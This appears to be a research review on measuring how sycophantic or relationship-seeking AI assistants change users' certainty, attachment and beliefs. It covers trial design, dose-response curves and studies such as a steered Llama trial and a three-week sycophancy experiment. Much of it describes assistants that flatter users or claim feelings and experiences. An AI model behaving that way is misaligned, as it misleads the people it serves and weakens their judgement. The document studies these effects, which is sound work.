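Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, also note that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. They showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so the same hedge is evidently a weaker dose of doubt in Japanese.

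Small changes in wording matter within a language too. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person hedges reduced overreliance on wrong answers among 404 people answering medical questions. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which compares percentages, labels and ordinary language as ways of showing confidence, notes that people's responses to spoken-style uncertainty depend heavily on phrasing. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), changing how finely the display broke down the AI's uncertainty also changed people's confidence in their own answers, by about a third of a standard deviation.

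For a trial, a plain statement is a better reference point than a hedged one because models seldom hedge unless asked. Researchers would need people to rate the hedged and emphatic wordings, in the language of the trial, before treating them as equal steps below and above the plain one.

### What the flattering assistant is compared with

The choice of comparison group can change the size of an effect and what it means. Suppose that after four weeks with a flattering assistant, candle sellers are on average 70% confident in their plans. All figures in this example are invented.

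| Comparison group | Average confidence | Apparent effect of flattery | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64% | +6 points | Does using this assistant change beliefs at all? |
| Default model | 67% | +3 points | Would more flattery than people get now make a difference? |
| Neutral model | 60% | +10 points | What does active agreement add? |
| Challenging model | 52% | +18 points | How much does it matter which side the assistant takes? |

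The measured effect of sycophancy depends on the comparison assistant. Comparing a sycophantic assistant with a challenging one gives the largest difference, but challenge has an effect of its own. For this reason, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* mainly compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of its five studies also included a challenging assistant.

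In their study of imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues instead compared sycophantic replies with ones that followed the human consensus, which was against the user, so their results answer the last question in the table. A neutral assistant may also put people off. Naveed and Fain's users rated their accuracy-first assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Users exchanged about as many messages with each, but the sessions were short and paid. Over several weeks, people might abandon the assistant they found less respectful, and those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the flattered group.

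The default model is the most realistic comparison but the least stable, because companies keep changing it and their models differ. Yu and Rau had AI raters score ten models' replies to real conflicts on their seven-point sycophancy scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 all averaged above 4.3. Adding flattery to one of those three would be a smaller change than adding it to Claude. Researchers would have to fix the model version for the whole trial and report its baseline sycophancy.

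A group without AI shows how beliefs would have changed anyway, but it differs from the other groups in more than agreeableness, because its members also miss the information in the chats and the time spent thinking about the subject. A conversation with an assistant about an unrelated subject controls for part of this difference.

### Which change in belief to measure

A belief can change in several ways, and an assistant may affect some without affecting others.

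| Outcome | What it records |
|---|---|
| Position | Which answer or side the person favours |
| Extremity | How far that position is from the middle of the scale |
| Certainty | How sure the person is of it |
| Accuracy | How close it is to the truth, where there is one |
| Calibration | Whether the person's certainty matches how often they are right |
| Incentivised choice | What the person does when money depends on it |

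Suppose a researcher asks the candle seller how many candles they will sell to strangers in the first month. Before using the assistant, the seller's best guess is 40, and they are 90% sure the number will be between 10 and 90. Four weeks later, the best guess is still 40, but the 90% range has narrowed to between 30 and 50. If the seller must sell 25 to pay the rent, the first range is a reason to keep the job, but the new range is a reason to resign because even its low end covers the rent. A researcher who asked only for a best guess would find no effect.

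If the seller sells 15 candles, only the first range contains the result. Even a well-calibrated person's 90% ranges miss one time in ten, so one miss doesn't prove overconfidence, and researchers would have to ask many such questions. If people's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues' slider ran from certainly false to certainly true, so it recorded side and certainty together. They separated them afterwards by placing zero at the midpoint and calculating two measures:

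switch = 1 if the belief changes sign, otherwise 0

shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

Here a is +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Someone who moves from 10 to 30 after a supportive reply has a shift of +20 and no switch. A fully sycophantic assistant always takes the user's side, so the shift is how much further the user has moved in the direction they already leaned. Someone who starts near the end of the scale has little room to move further, so a trial should avoid topics on which most people already hold extreme views.

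Beliefs also drift without any help from an assistant, so a trial should compare groups while allowing for where each person started:

belief after = a + b × dose + c × belief before + error

In this equation, a is a constant and b is the effect of one unit of dose among people who began with the same belief. If beliefs before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the starting belief removes about half the random variation (0.7² = 0.49), so the trial can use about half as many participants.

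### Answers that don't move, and answers that move for the wrong reason

People who are asked to rate a belief repeatedly often give the same answer as before. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people repeatedly saw whether an AI's answer was right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. An unchanged rating may mean that the belief stayed the same, but the person could also have rounded to a familiar number, got tired or changed their mind too little to bother moving the slider.

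If two-thirds of the answers in a chatbot trial also stayed the same, an average rise of 2 points would mean that the other third rose by about 6 points on average. Researchers should report both the share of people whose answers changed and the size of the change. Asking several questions about each belief would also help, because a small change may show up in one answer but not another.

Some answers may also change because participants have guessed what the study is about, which researchers call a demand effect. Twenty-six of Sun and Wang's participants complained that the complimentary, adaptive assistant was too agreeable, and one compared it to a "yes man". People who notice this might say they have become more certain because they think the researchers expect it, or less certain to show that flattery doesn't work on them. This bias would probably be worst at the highest doses, where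 the flattery is easiest to spot.

Researchers can reduce the problem by describing the study in general terms, mixing the important questions with unrelated ones and asking at the end what participants thought its purpose was. Paid choices also help. For example, the candle seller could choose between $10 if a market stall sells at least ten candles on Saturday and a 60% chance of $10. If they pick the stall, they presumably think its chances are better than 60%, and a false answer could cost them money. But people may think harder about a bet than they would in ordinary life. Quarrels are also hard to bet on because they often have no agreed answer.

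Asking the same questions every week can change beliefs. People may try to be consistent with their earlier answers, or read about a subject because they keep being asked about it. Wu and colleagues marked each participant's first answer on the slider when asking for the second, which makes small changes easy to report but may keep the second answer close to the first. The shift towards the AI's position grew by about 0.15 points with each successive judgement, or about 3.5 points over a session of 24. If a weekly trial had that much drift, researchers could mistake growing familiarity with the questionnaire for a growing effect of the assistant.

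Researchers can subtract the comparison group's drift because that group answers the same questionnaire, but this fails if the questions affect flattered users differently. For instance, being asked every week how sure they are might make flattered users more sceptical of the assistant. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some people at each dose to answer only at the start and the end. If flattery has a larger effect on them than on the people who answered every week, the weekly questions probably reduced its effect.

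## Does a stronger dose change people more?

Most experiments on sycophancy test only one or two doses. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one. Two doses aren't enough to show whether the effect levels off or reverses as sycophancy increases, because a straight line fits any two points. A reversal is plausible. People in Yu and Rau's experiments trusted neutral or affirming replies more than very flattering ones, and the suspicious users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations did worst at intermediate levels of sycophancy.

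Drug developers face the same problem when choosing a dose and have designed trials to deal with it. One large chatbot trial used a similar design, but it varied how much the assistant behaved like a friend, and sycophancy changed only indirectly.

### Several doses and several possible curves

In a dose-ranging trial, researchers randomly assign people to parallel groups, where one group takes a placebo and each of the others takes a different dose. Companies often test only a few doses, mostly strong ones, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014). The US Food and Drug Administration cites international guidance that developers should try to work out the whole dose-response curve instead of comparing doses in pairs.

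Before the trial, the researchers write down plausible shapes for the curve. Three common ones are below, where d is the dose and E₀ is the average outcome at zero dose.

| Curve | Average outcome at dose d | What it would mean for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | E₀ + b × d | Each extra step of flattery adds the same amount |
| Emax | E₀ + Emax × d / (ED₅₀ + d) | Early steps add most, and the effect levels off |
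| Inverted U | E₀ + b × d − c × d² | The effect grows up to a dose of b / 2c, then shrinks |

In the Emax curve, Emax is the largest effect the treatment could have and ED₅₀ is the dose that produces half that effect. If E₀ is 2, Emax is 10 and ED₅₀ is 1, the average outcome is 7 at a dose of 1, 8.7 at a dose of 2 and 10 at a dose of 4. It never reaches 12, however high the dose.

Most drugs follow the Emax curve, in which the effect levels off as the dose rises, typically because no receptors are left for the drug to act on. The FDA cites an analysis of 76 dose-ranging studies in which this curve adequately described all but one of 33 drugs. Flattery has no such physical limit, but users may notice strong flattery and stop believing the assistant. A trial of sycophancy should therefore include an inverted U, in which the effect rises and then falls, among the curves it considers.

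### What a trial of "none" and "maximum" would miss

Suppose researchers randomly assign 500 people to five doses of sycophancy, 100 to each, and measure how much their certainty about a plan rises over four weeks on a scale from 0 to 100. These results are made up:

| Dose | Average rise in certainty |
|---|---|
| 0. None | 2 points |
| 1. Low | 5 points |
| 2. Medium | 8 points |
| 3. High | 6 points |
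| 4. Maximum | 2 points |

The medium dose adds 6 points, but researchers who tested only "none" and "maximum" would miss this. They would find a rise of 2 points in both groups and conclude that sycophancy has no effect. A company could then cite their trial as evidence that its mildly flattering assistant is harmless, since even extreme flattery did nothing. Researchers who tested only "none" and "medium" would be wrong if they assumed that stronger flattery must be even worse.

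### Testing for a trend, then fitting a curve

Researchers can analyse a trial like this with MCP-Mod, short for "multiple comparison procedure – modelling". They first test whether the outcome changes with dose and, if it does, fit a curve relating the two.

For the test, they turn each candidate shape into a set of weights, one per dose, that add up to zero. They multiply each group's average by its weight and add up the results. If the true curve is flat, the total should be close to zero. The better the averages match a shape, the larger its total tends to be. Dividing by the standard error, which measures how much the total would vary by chance, puts the shapes on a common scale. If individual changes in certainty have an SD of 15 points, the made-up trial gives these scores:

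| Shape | Weights for doses 0 to 4 | Total | Total ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Emax (with ED₅₀ = 1) | −13, −1, 3, 5, 6 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Inverted U | −2, 1, 2, 1, −2 | 19 | 3.4 |

A single test for a rise would need a score above 1.64 to be significant at the 5% level. Testing three shapes gives chance more opportunities to produce a high score, so the threshold rises to about 2. The inverted U passes easily and the other two fail. The researchers would then fit the inverted U to the data, which gives

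average rise = 1.7 + 5.5 × d − 1.36 × d²

This curve peaks at a dose of about 2, where certainty rises by about 7 points. It also gives an estimate for doses nobody received, such as one halfway between low and medium.

If the researchers had listed only the straight line and the Emax curve, they would have found nothing. The problem was milder in simulations described in the FDA's review, where the chance of detecting an effect was 14 percentage points lower when the true shape was missing from the list than the average for the other shapes. Older tests that assume a steady rise also lose much of their power when the curve turns down, and MCP-Mod did better than one of them then. But each shape added to the list makes the test a little less efficient. The companies that proposed MCP-Mod recommended three to seven shapes and four to seven doses besides placebo. EMA gives a minimum of three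 doses, including placebo, for the test and four for fitting a curve.

A trial large enough to detect a trend is usually too small to estimate the curve well, as the EMA points out. In the made-up trial, the medium group's average is 2 points above the high group's, but the standard error of that difference is 2.1. The researchers could be fairly confident that the curve turns down somewhere, but not that the medium dose is worse than the high dose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference, they would need nearly 900 people in each group instead of 100.

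EMA considered MCP-Mod because it is used for drugs, but the "dose" can be any quantity whose values can be ordered and whose differences are meaningful. Average ratings of how sycophantic an assistant seems would probably qualify.

Drug research also shows why the main curve should use the assigned dose. The FDA notes that a large tumour can make the body clear some drugs faster, so patients with little drug in their blood may do badly because they were sicker to begin with.

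### A model with an adjustable wish for friendship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested five doses of a trait they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, displays emotion, claims to have had experiences, tells the user about itself and shows a personal interest in them. This is broader than warmth, because an assistant can be warm without claiming to have had experiences.

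The researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by adding a direction to its activations, as Buchan had done with a smaller model. They found the direction by training:

1. Three AI models wrote thousands of example conversations. Each example paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message.
2. A training program adjusted the direction, v, until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more probable.
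3. The researchers trained 32 directions, using two sizes of model and different layers within them, and chose one that gave strong control over the trait without making the replies much less coherent.

The dose, λ, is the multiple of v that the researchers add. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is friendliest at +1, and is cold and formal at −1.

Steering gave finer control than written instructions. Raising λ by one unit increased the model's relationship-seeking score, as judged by an AI rater on a ten-point scale, by 2.39 points. Equivalent steps in a written prompt increased it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Steering was also much harder for users to override. When simulated users asked for a change of style partway through a conversation, for instance by telling the assistant to act more like a tool, prompted models shifted by about 4 points, while strongly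 steered ones shifted by less than 0.25.

The unsteered Llama changed its behavior on request about as readily as the prompted models did, so people at the middle dose could have changed their own dose. Partly for this reason, the researchers left that group out of their main comparison, which compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

They then checked the doses on 297 people, who rated prewritten and live conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Between −1 and +1, the ratings rose in a straight line with λ, and the replies' coherence showed no significant trend. Quality seemed to suffer at −1.5 and +1.5, so the researchers dropped those doses.

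Kirk and colleagues also used AI to rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The models got friendlier over that period. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at λ = 0.27, which is between the middle dose and the next one up.

### Five doses for a month

The main trial ran between April and June 2025. Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 completed at least one conversation, with about 400 at each of the five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1). They talked to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, or roughly two to three hours in total. About 91% were still taking part at the end, and dropout did not differ detectably between groups.

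The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and half to discuss British policy. Within each group, a random half had an assistant that remembered earlier conversations. A separate study gave 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool one session at one of the same five doses, then surveyed them again about a month later.

The table shows the average difference between people at the two positive doses and people at the two negative doses, either at the end of the month or averaged across it. All scales run from 0 to 100.

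| Outcome | Difference in points | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable the assistant was | +7.4 | Peaks at a moderate dose |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 | Peaks at a moderate dose |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No overall difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Peaks at a moderate dose |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Peaks at a moderate dose |
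| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Peaks at a moderate dose |
| Belief that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | Curved |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 | Roughly straight |

Liking and attachment were highest at about +0.5 and lower at +1. People evidently preferred an assistant somewhat friendlier than usual to one as friendly as the researchers could make it.

The belief that AI really is conscious kept rising up to the strongest dose. Kirk and colleagues measured it with five questions, including whether AI can feel emotions and whether it feels pain when insulted. Most participants remained sceptical, and the 4.9-point shift was modest, but the continued rise means that a fall in liking at high doses is poor evidence that beliefs have stopped changing. A company that tuned its assistant by users' ratings alone would settle near +0.5, avoiding the strongest effect on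 this belief. But ratings would give it no reason to go lower, even though a straight line implies that every step down would reduce the effect.

One result resembles the made-up trial. At the end of the month, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. The rates were similar for the two positive doses and the two negative ones (p = 0.389), so comparing only those two groups would have missed the effect of dose. Across the full range of doses, the rate did vary significantly. Goodbyes were most common at a moderately friendly dose, but also fairly common at the coldest. The researchers suspect that people were curious how such a cold assistant would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest assistant, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

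I​n their preregistered plan, Kirk and colleagues had intended only to compare positive with negative doses. They gave priority to curves after seeing how far the results were from a straight line. For each outcome they fitted up to three powers of the dose,

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × λ + β₂ × λ² + β₃ × λ³

and kept the version with the best balance between fit and simplicity. The cubic version usually won. It has four adjustable numbers and only five doses to fit, so it can bend to follow chance differences between groups. That makes the location of the peak less certain than the fall in liking at the top dose. The researchers report that their main findings also held when they treated the doses as separate categories.

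### Twenty conversations

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking assistants 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, a reduction of 62%. Tolerance explains only about half of this reduction. As people tired slightly of the friendliness, their ratings of the relationship-seeking assistants fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding assistants rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points, as people got used to the lack of friendliness.

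The gap in helpfulness ratings did not change in this way. Users' view of the assistant as a friend rather than a tool was 14.5 points stronger at the friendly doses. This view had formed by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same. People can evidently come to enjoy an assistant less without changing how they think of it.

Two measures of attachment moved in opposite directions. Overall, the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, while sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week. Both changed faster at friendlier doses. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. People were asked whether they were sad that their conversations were finished "this week", and in week four they were finished for good. Some of the apparent growth in attachment may therefore be a reaction to losing the assistant.

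The statistical model let the trend over time vary only linearly with dose, so it could not detect a change in which dose people liked best. If the favourite dose had drifted from +0.5 towards 0 as the novelty wore off, the analysis would have shown only a general decline in the appeal of friendliness.

The trial also provides little evidence about how beliefs in AI consciousness developed, because the researchers asked about them only at the end. Their evidence that repetition matters comes from comparing the trial with the separate study, in which one session with a friendlier assistant had no detectable effect on these beliefs (+0.63 points, p = 0.569). The researchers randomly assigned the dose within each study, so each estimate is sound on its own. The comparison between the studies is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty.

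Timing is a bigger problem, because people in the month-long trial answered the questions straight after their last conversation, whereas people in the single-session study answered about a month after their only one. That one conversation might have shifted their beliefs by several points for a few days. The results therefore fit both an effect that accumulates over twenty sessions and one that appears after each session and soon fades. To tell these apart, researchers would have to question some people straight after one conversation and others a month after their twentieth.

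### Wanting the assistant more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern from addiction research, in which people want something more even as they enjoy it less. They estimated the trend in each participant's liking for the assistant and in their sadness when the week's conversations ended. Liking fell while sadness rose for 23.4% of participants, whom the researchers counted as showing signs of dependency.

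The relationship-seeking doses produced about one extra case for every 20 people compared with the relationship-avoiding doses, which implies rates of roughly 26% and 21%, respectively. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy produced one extra case per 28 people. Combining a friendly assistant with emotional topics produced one extra case per 12 people, compared with a cold assistant and policy.

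These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the classification depends only on whether each trend goes up or down. Someone whose liking fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point could count. Even the cold assistant, which few people would expect to cause dependency, had a rate of about one in five. The jump in sadness in the final week would also have pushed people into this category. But the doses were assigned at random, so these weaknesses don't readily explain why the rate was higher at the friendly doses. When Kirk and colleagues measured the size of the gap between the two trends, they also found larger gaps in the friendly, emotional conditions. The analysis was exploratory, and it is better evidence of a shift in people's feelings than of a disorder.

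The trial gives little evidence that the dose affects a particular minority much more than everyone else. Heavy users of AI reported 11 points more sadness than people who rarely or never used it, and people who were already enthusiastic about friendly AI reported more attachment, but these differences appeared across all the assistants. In 104 tests of whether any characteristic changed the effect of combining a friendly assistant with emotional topics, none was significant after correction for the number of tests. That correction is strict enough to hide moderate differences, and the sample came from the general population, so it would have included few people in an acute crisis.

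### No measurable effect on wellbeing

A friendlier assistant slightly improved people's mood, by 2.9 points, just after each conversation, and this benefit shrank over the month. The friendlier assistant had no detectable effect on their mental health. The difference in emotional health, a score that combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was −0.02 SD (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people, was 0.05 SD (−0.04 to 0.13).

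Those intervals are narrow enough to show that a month of short conversations has at most a small average effect, good or bad. Years of use, or several hours a day, could still cause harm.

People who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.09 SD (0.02 to 0.17). The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, because compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved by 0.16 SD and the emotional group had barely changed. But this comparison is between people in two different studies, so it has the same weakness as the comparison about consciousness.

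### How much of this was sycophancy

On standard questions, the steered model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used five doses from −1 to +1, so if the rise was steady, sycophancy would have gone from about 46% to about 80% across them. The people with the friendliest assistant were therefore also talking to a much more sycophantic one, and the trial can't show which trait caused any of its effects.

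The main result about beliefs is more likely due to the assistant displaying emotions and claiming to have had experiences than to sycophancy. These behaviors give users direct, if misleading, evidence that the assistant is conscious, even if it never agrees with them. This belief is also about the assistant itself, which users can observe while they talk to it. Whether an agreeable assistant makes a candle seller surer of a business plan is a different question, and the straight line for consciousness is only weak evidence that the curve for the business plan would also be straight.

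The policy conversations concern beliefs closer to the ones people worry about. Participants chose from 25 topics drawn from opinion polls and rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation, which let the researchers test whether a friendlier assistant changed more minds. Kirk and colleagues leave those results to a separate manuscript. The results will mainly be about persuasion, because the assistant argued for the policy whatever the participant thought.

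*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* varied sycophancy itself in a three-week experiment. Participants had a challenging, neutral or sycophantic assistant, or no AI. People generally preferred to take problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. Feeling understood by the assistant statistically accounted for 59% of the difference, and greater certainty did not explain it. The researchers didn't randomise how understood people felt, so this evidence about the cause is suggestive at best. Three levels of sycophancy are enough to test for a trend by EMA's rule, but too few to fit a curve.

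## Does the effect grow or fade with repeated use?

Kirk and colleagues tracked people's feelings about the assistant over twenty conversations but asked about their beliefs only at the end. Velez and colleagues' weekly estimates were flat, but they come largely from people who had not yet encountered the argument. Neither trial can show whether the twentieth flattering conversation changes a belief as much as the first.

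To answer that, researchers have to compare trends between groups. The usual model is

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × flattery + β₂ × week + β₃ × (flattery × week) + error

Flattery is 1 for people using the flattering assistant and 0 for people using the neutral one. If weeks count from zero, β₁ is the gap between the groups at the start, β₂ is the weekly change in the neutral group, and β₃ is the weekly change in the gap.

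A β₃ of zero means different things depending on whether people keep discussing the same topic. If the candle seller discusses the same plan every week, a constant gap means the later conversations added nothing to the effect of the first. If the seller brings a new plan every week, it means each conversation had as much effect as the first.

### Tolerance and three things that look like it

If flattered users' certainty rises less each week, they may be developing tolerance, but a similar pattern can appear because the novelty wears off, ratings approach the top of the scale, or users drop out of the study.

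People often react strongly to any new assistant and then get used to it. If this happens equally in both groups, β₃ is unaffected. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a shared trend in the other direction, in which people found a chatbot more useful over successive sessions whether or not the researchers had personalised it. Someone who followed only the personalised group might have attributed the increase to personalisation. But praise from a machine may also be a novelty, and that novelty would wear off only in the flattered group. Researchers could check for this by giving people a new assistant with a different name and manner but the same degree of flattery. If the initial strong response returned, novelty would be the more likely explanation.

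A scale that stops at 100 can also make a steady response look like a weakening one. In the earlier example, a seller who took encouraging replies at face value multiplied the odds of success by 1.5 each time. Six such replies raise the seller's estimate from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77%, 84%, 88% and then 92%. The gains shrink from 10 points to less than 4, although the seller responds to the sixth reply as strongly as to the first. Analysing odds instead of percentages would reveal this, as would choosing topics on which people start near the middle.

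Dropout can make an effect seem to grow even if each person's response stays the same. Suppose flattery raises certainty by 8 points in 60 people and does nothing to another 40, who find it grating. The average rise is 4.8 points. If half of the 40 quit, the average among those left is (60 × 8) ÷ 80 = 6 points.

Long studies lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and only 439 of the original 1,182 responded again about a year later. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and uses that model to adjust the results, so the adjustment is only as good as the model.

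### What repetition alone does to belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated the effect at 0.37 SD (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

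Few of these experiments used more than three repetitions. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, used up to 27. They showed people obscure but true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each statement was. A week later, the same people rated those statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

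| Times shown a week earlier | Average rating, first experiment (51 people) | Average rating, second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight added 0.52 in total, and the eighteen after that added 0.09. Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of the number of showings adds about the same amount, fitted better than a straight line. They note that such a curve never stops rising, although the gains eventually become too small to matter.

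However, they didn't compare the logarithmic curve with one that levels off, such as the Emax curve, which fits these averages better. With a starting value of 3.64, a maximum gain of 1.2 and half of that gain after one showing, the Emax curve passes within 0.1 points of all five averages in the second experiment. The best logarithmic curve is off by nearly 0.2 points on three of them. So further repetition may have stopped having an effect around the ninth showing. Some people may also have been close to the top of the six-point scale by then.

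Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022) tested repetition in a setting closer to ordinary life than an hour of trivia, by texting trivia statements to 435 people over 15 days. People saw each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and repetition increased belief there too.

An assistant seldom repeats itself word for word, but repeating the gist of a claim can also increase belief in it. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect of repetition was 0.63 SD when only the gist was repeated and 0.36 SD when the wording was identical. Only 16 of the 366 estimates involved gist, and the difference was not significant. Repetition can also increase belief in claims that people are inclined to reject. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes one such case.

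These experiments suggest that an assistant could make a view seem truer just by restating it, without any compliments or new arguments, and that the first few restatements would have most of the effect. But the statements were new to most participants, whereas a sycophantic assistant repeats what the user already thinks. If someone has told themselves for ten years that their brother is selfish, hearing it again would probably strengthen that belief less than it would strengthen their belief in a business idea they had last week.

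Repetition can backfire when it looks like persuasion. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which the founder of a microcredit scheme said up to seven times in a newspaper interview that microcredit reduces poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief in the claim. Flattery might avoid this reaction for longer because it doesn't seem like an attempt to persuade.

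### Why liking can fade while a belief keeps shifting

*Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that people like an advertisement most after about ten exposures, while their memory of it improves steadily and doesn't level off before the eighth. Memory isn't the same as belief, but the results show that different responses to a repeated message can change in different ways.

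Pillai and colleagues (2023) texted people headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, over 15 days. Repeated wrongdoings seemed less unethical than new ones, even though repetition made invented headlines seem truer.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. People's stated intention to follow the chatbot's suggestions fell slightly during the trial, while their step counts rose by about 69 a day. They may have needed the suggestions less once walking had become a habit.

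Flattery may keep shifting a user's beliefs after the user has stopped enjoying it. Enjoyment is mostly a reaction to the current conversation, whereas beliefs also reflect the effects of earlier ones. Even a user who is bored by the twentieth reply will come away with a stronger belief if that reply still strengthens it a little. The enjoyment and the change in belief may also come from different parts of the reply, as they seemed to in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments.

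### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

The longest experiment to vary sycophancy itself is in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford and colleagues. It is one of five main studies in the paper, and the shorter ones help to explain its results.

Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 people what kinds of support they wanted when seeking advice. People valued emotional support (0.77 SD) and recognition of their strengths (0.64 SD) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Another 391 people then discussed a real problem with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic assistant higher on emotional support (0.54 SD) and recognition (0.73 SD), which the first group had valued more from someone close, but no higher on practical advice.

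In the next study, 592 people had just one such conversation and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

In the three-week study, the researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or to no AI, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They used one instruction to make the sycophantic version affirm the user's views. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter anyway, they ran the neutral version's replies through the model again to remove validating language. They gave the challenging version a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask for flaws in their own reasoning.

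People in the AI groups were asked to have twelve conversations, four a week, of at least seven turns each. For each one, they chose from 16 personal topics that the researchers had built around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The assistants kept no memory between conversations. About 84% of people in these groups completed all twelve, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three assistants.

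| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close people over AI as a source of advice | Weaker by 0.19 SD |
| Satisfaction with social life | Lower by 0.20 SD (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference (−0.03 SD) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference (−0.08 SD) |
| Certainty about one's own perspective | No significant difference |
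| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference (0.01 SD) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference (0.06 SD) |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | Uncertain (0.11 SD, p = 0.080) |

Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood by the assistant increased over the three weeks. It rose in both groups, but more steeply in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The assistant had no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase can't have come from it learning more about each person. Participants may have become more comfortable confiding in it, or better at explaining themselves.

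The weaker preference for human advice looks much less like an effect that builds up over time. The difference between the groups emerged early and then persisted. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, but most of that shift had happened earlier.

The effect on social satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered it in advance as exploratory. They think people came to judge their friends by a higher standard. People felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. That gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, although the researchers didn't randomise the gap itself. They also considered whether the sycophantic assistant had turned people against those they were quarrelling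 with, but in an extra study of 1,099 people, one conversation with it did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

This null result fits the suspicion that condemnation caused part of the much larger effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, though the questions in those experiments were different.

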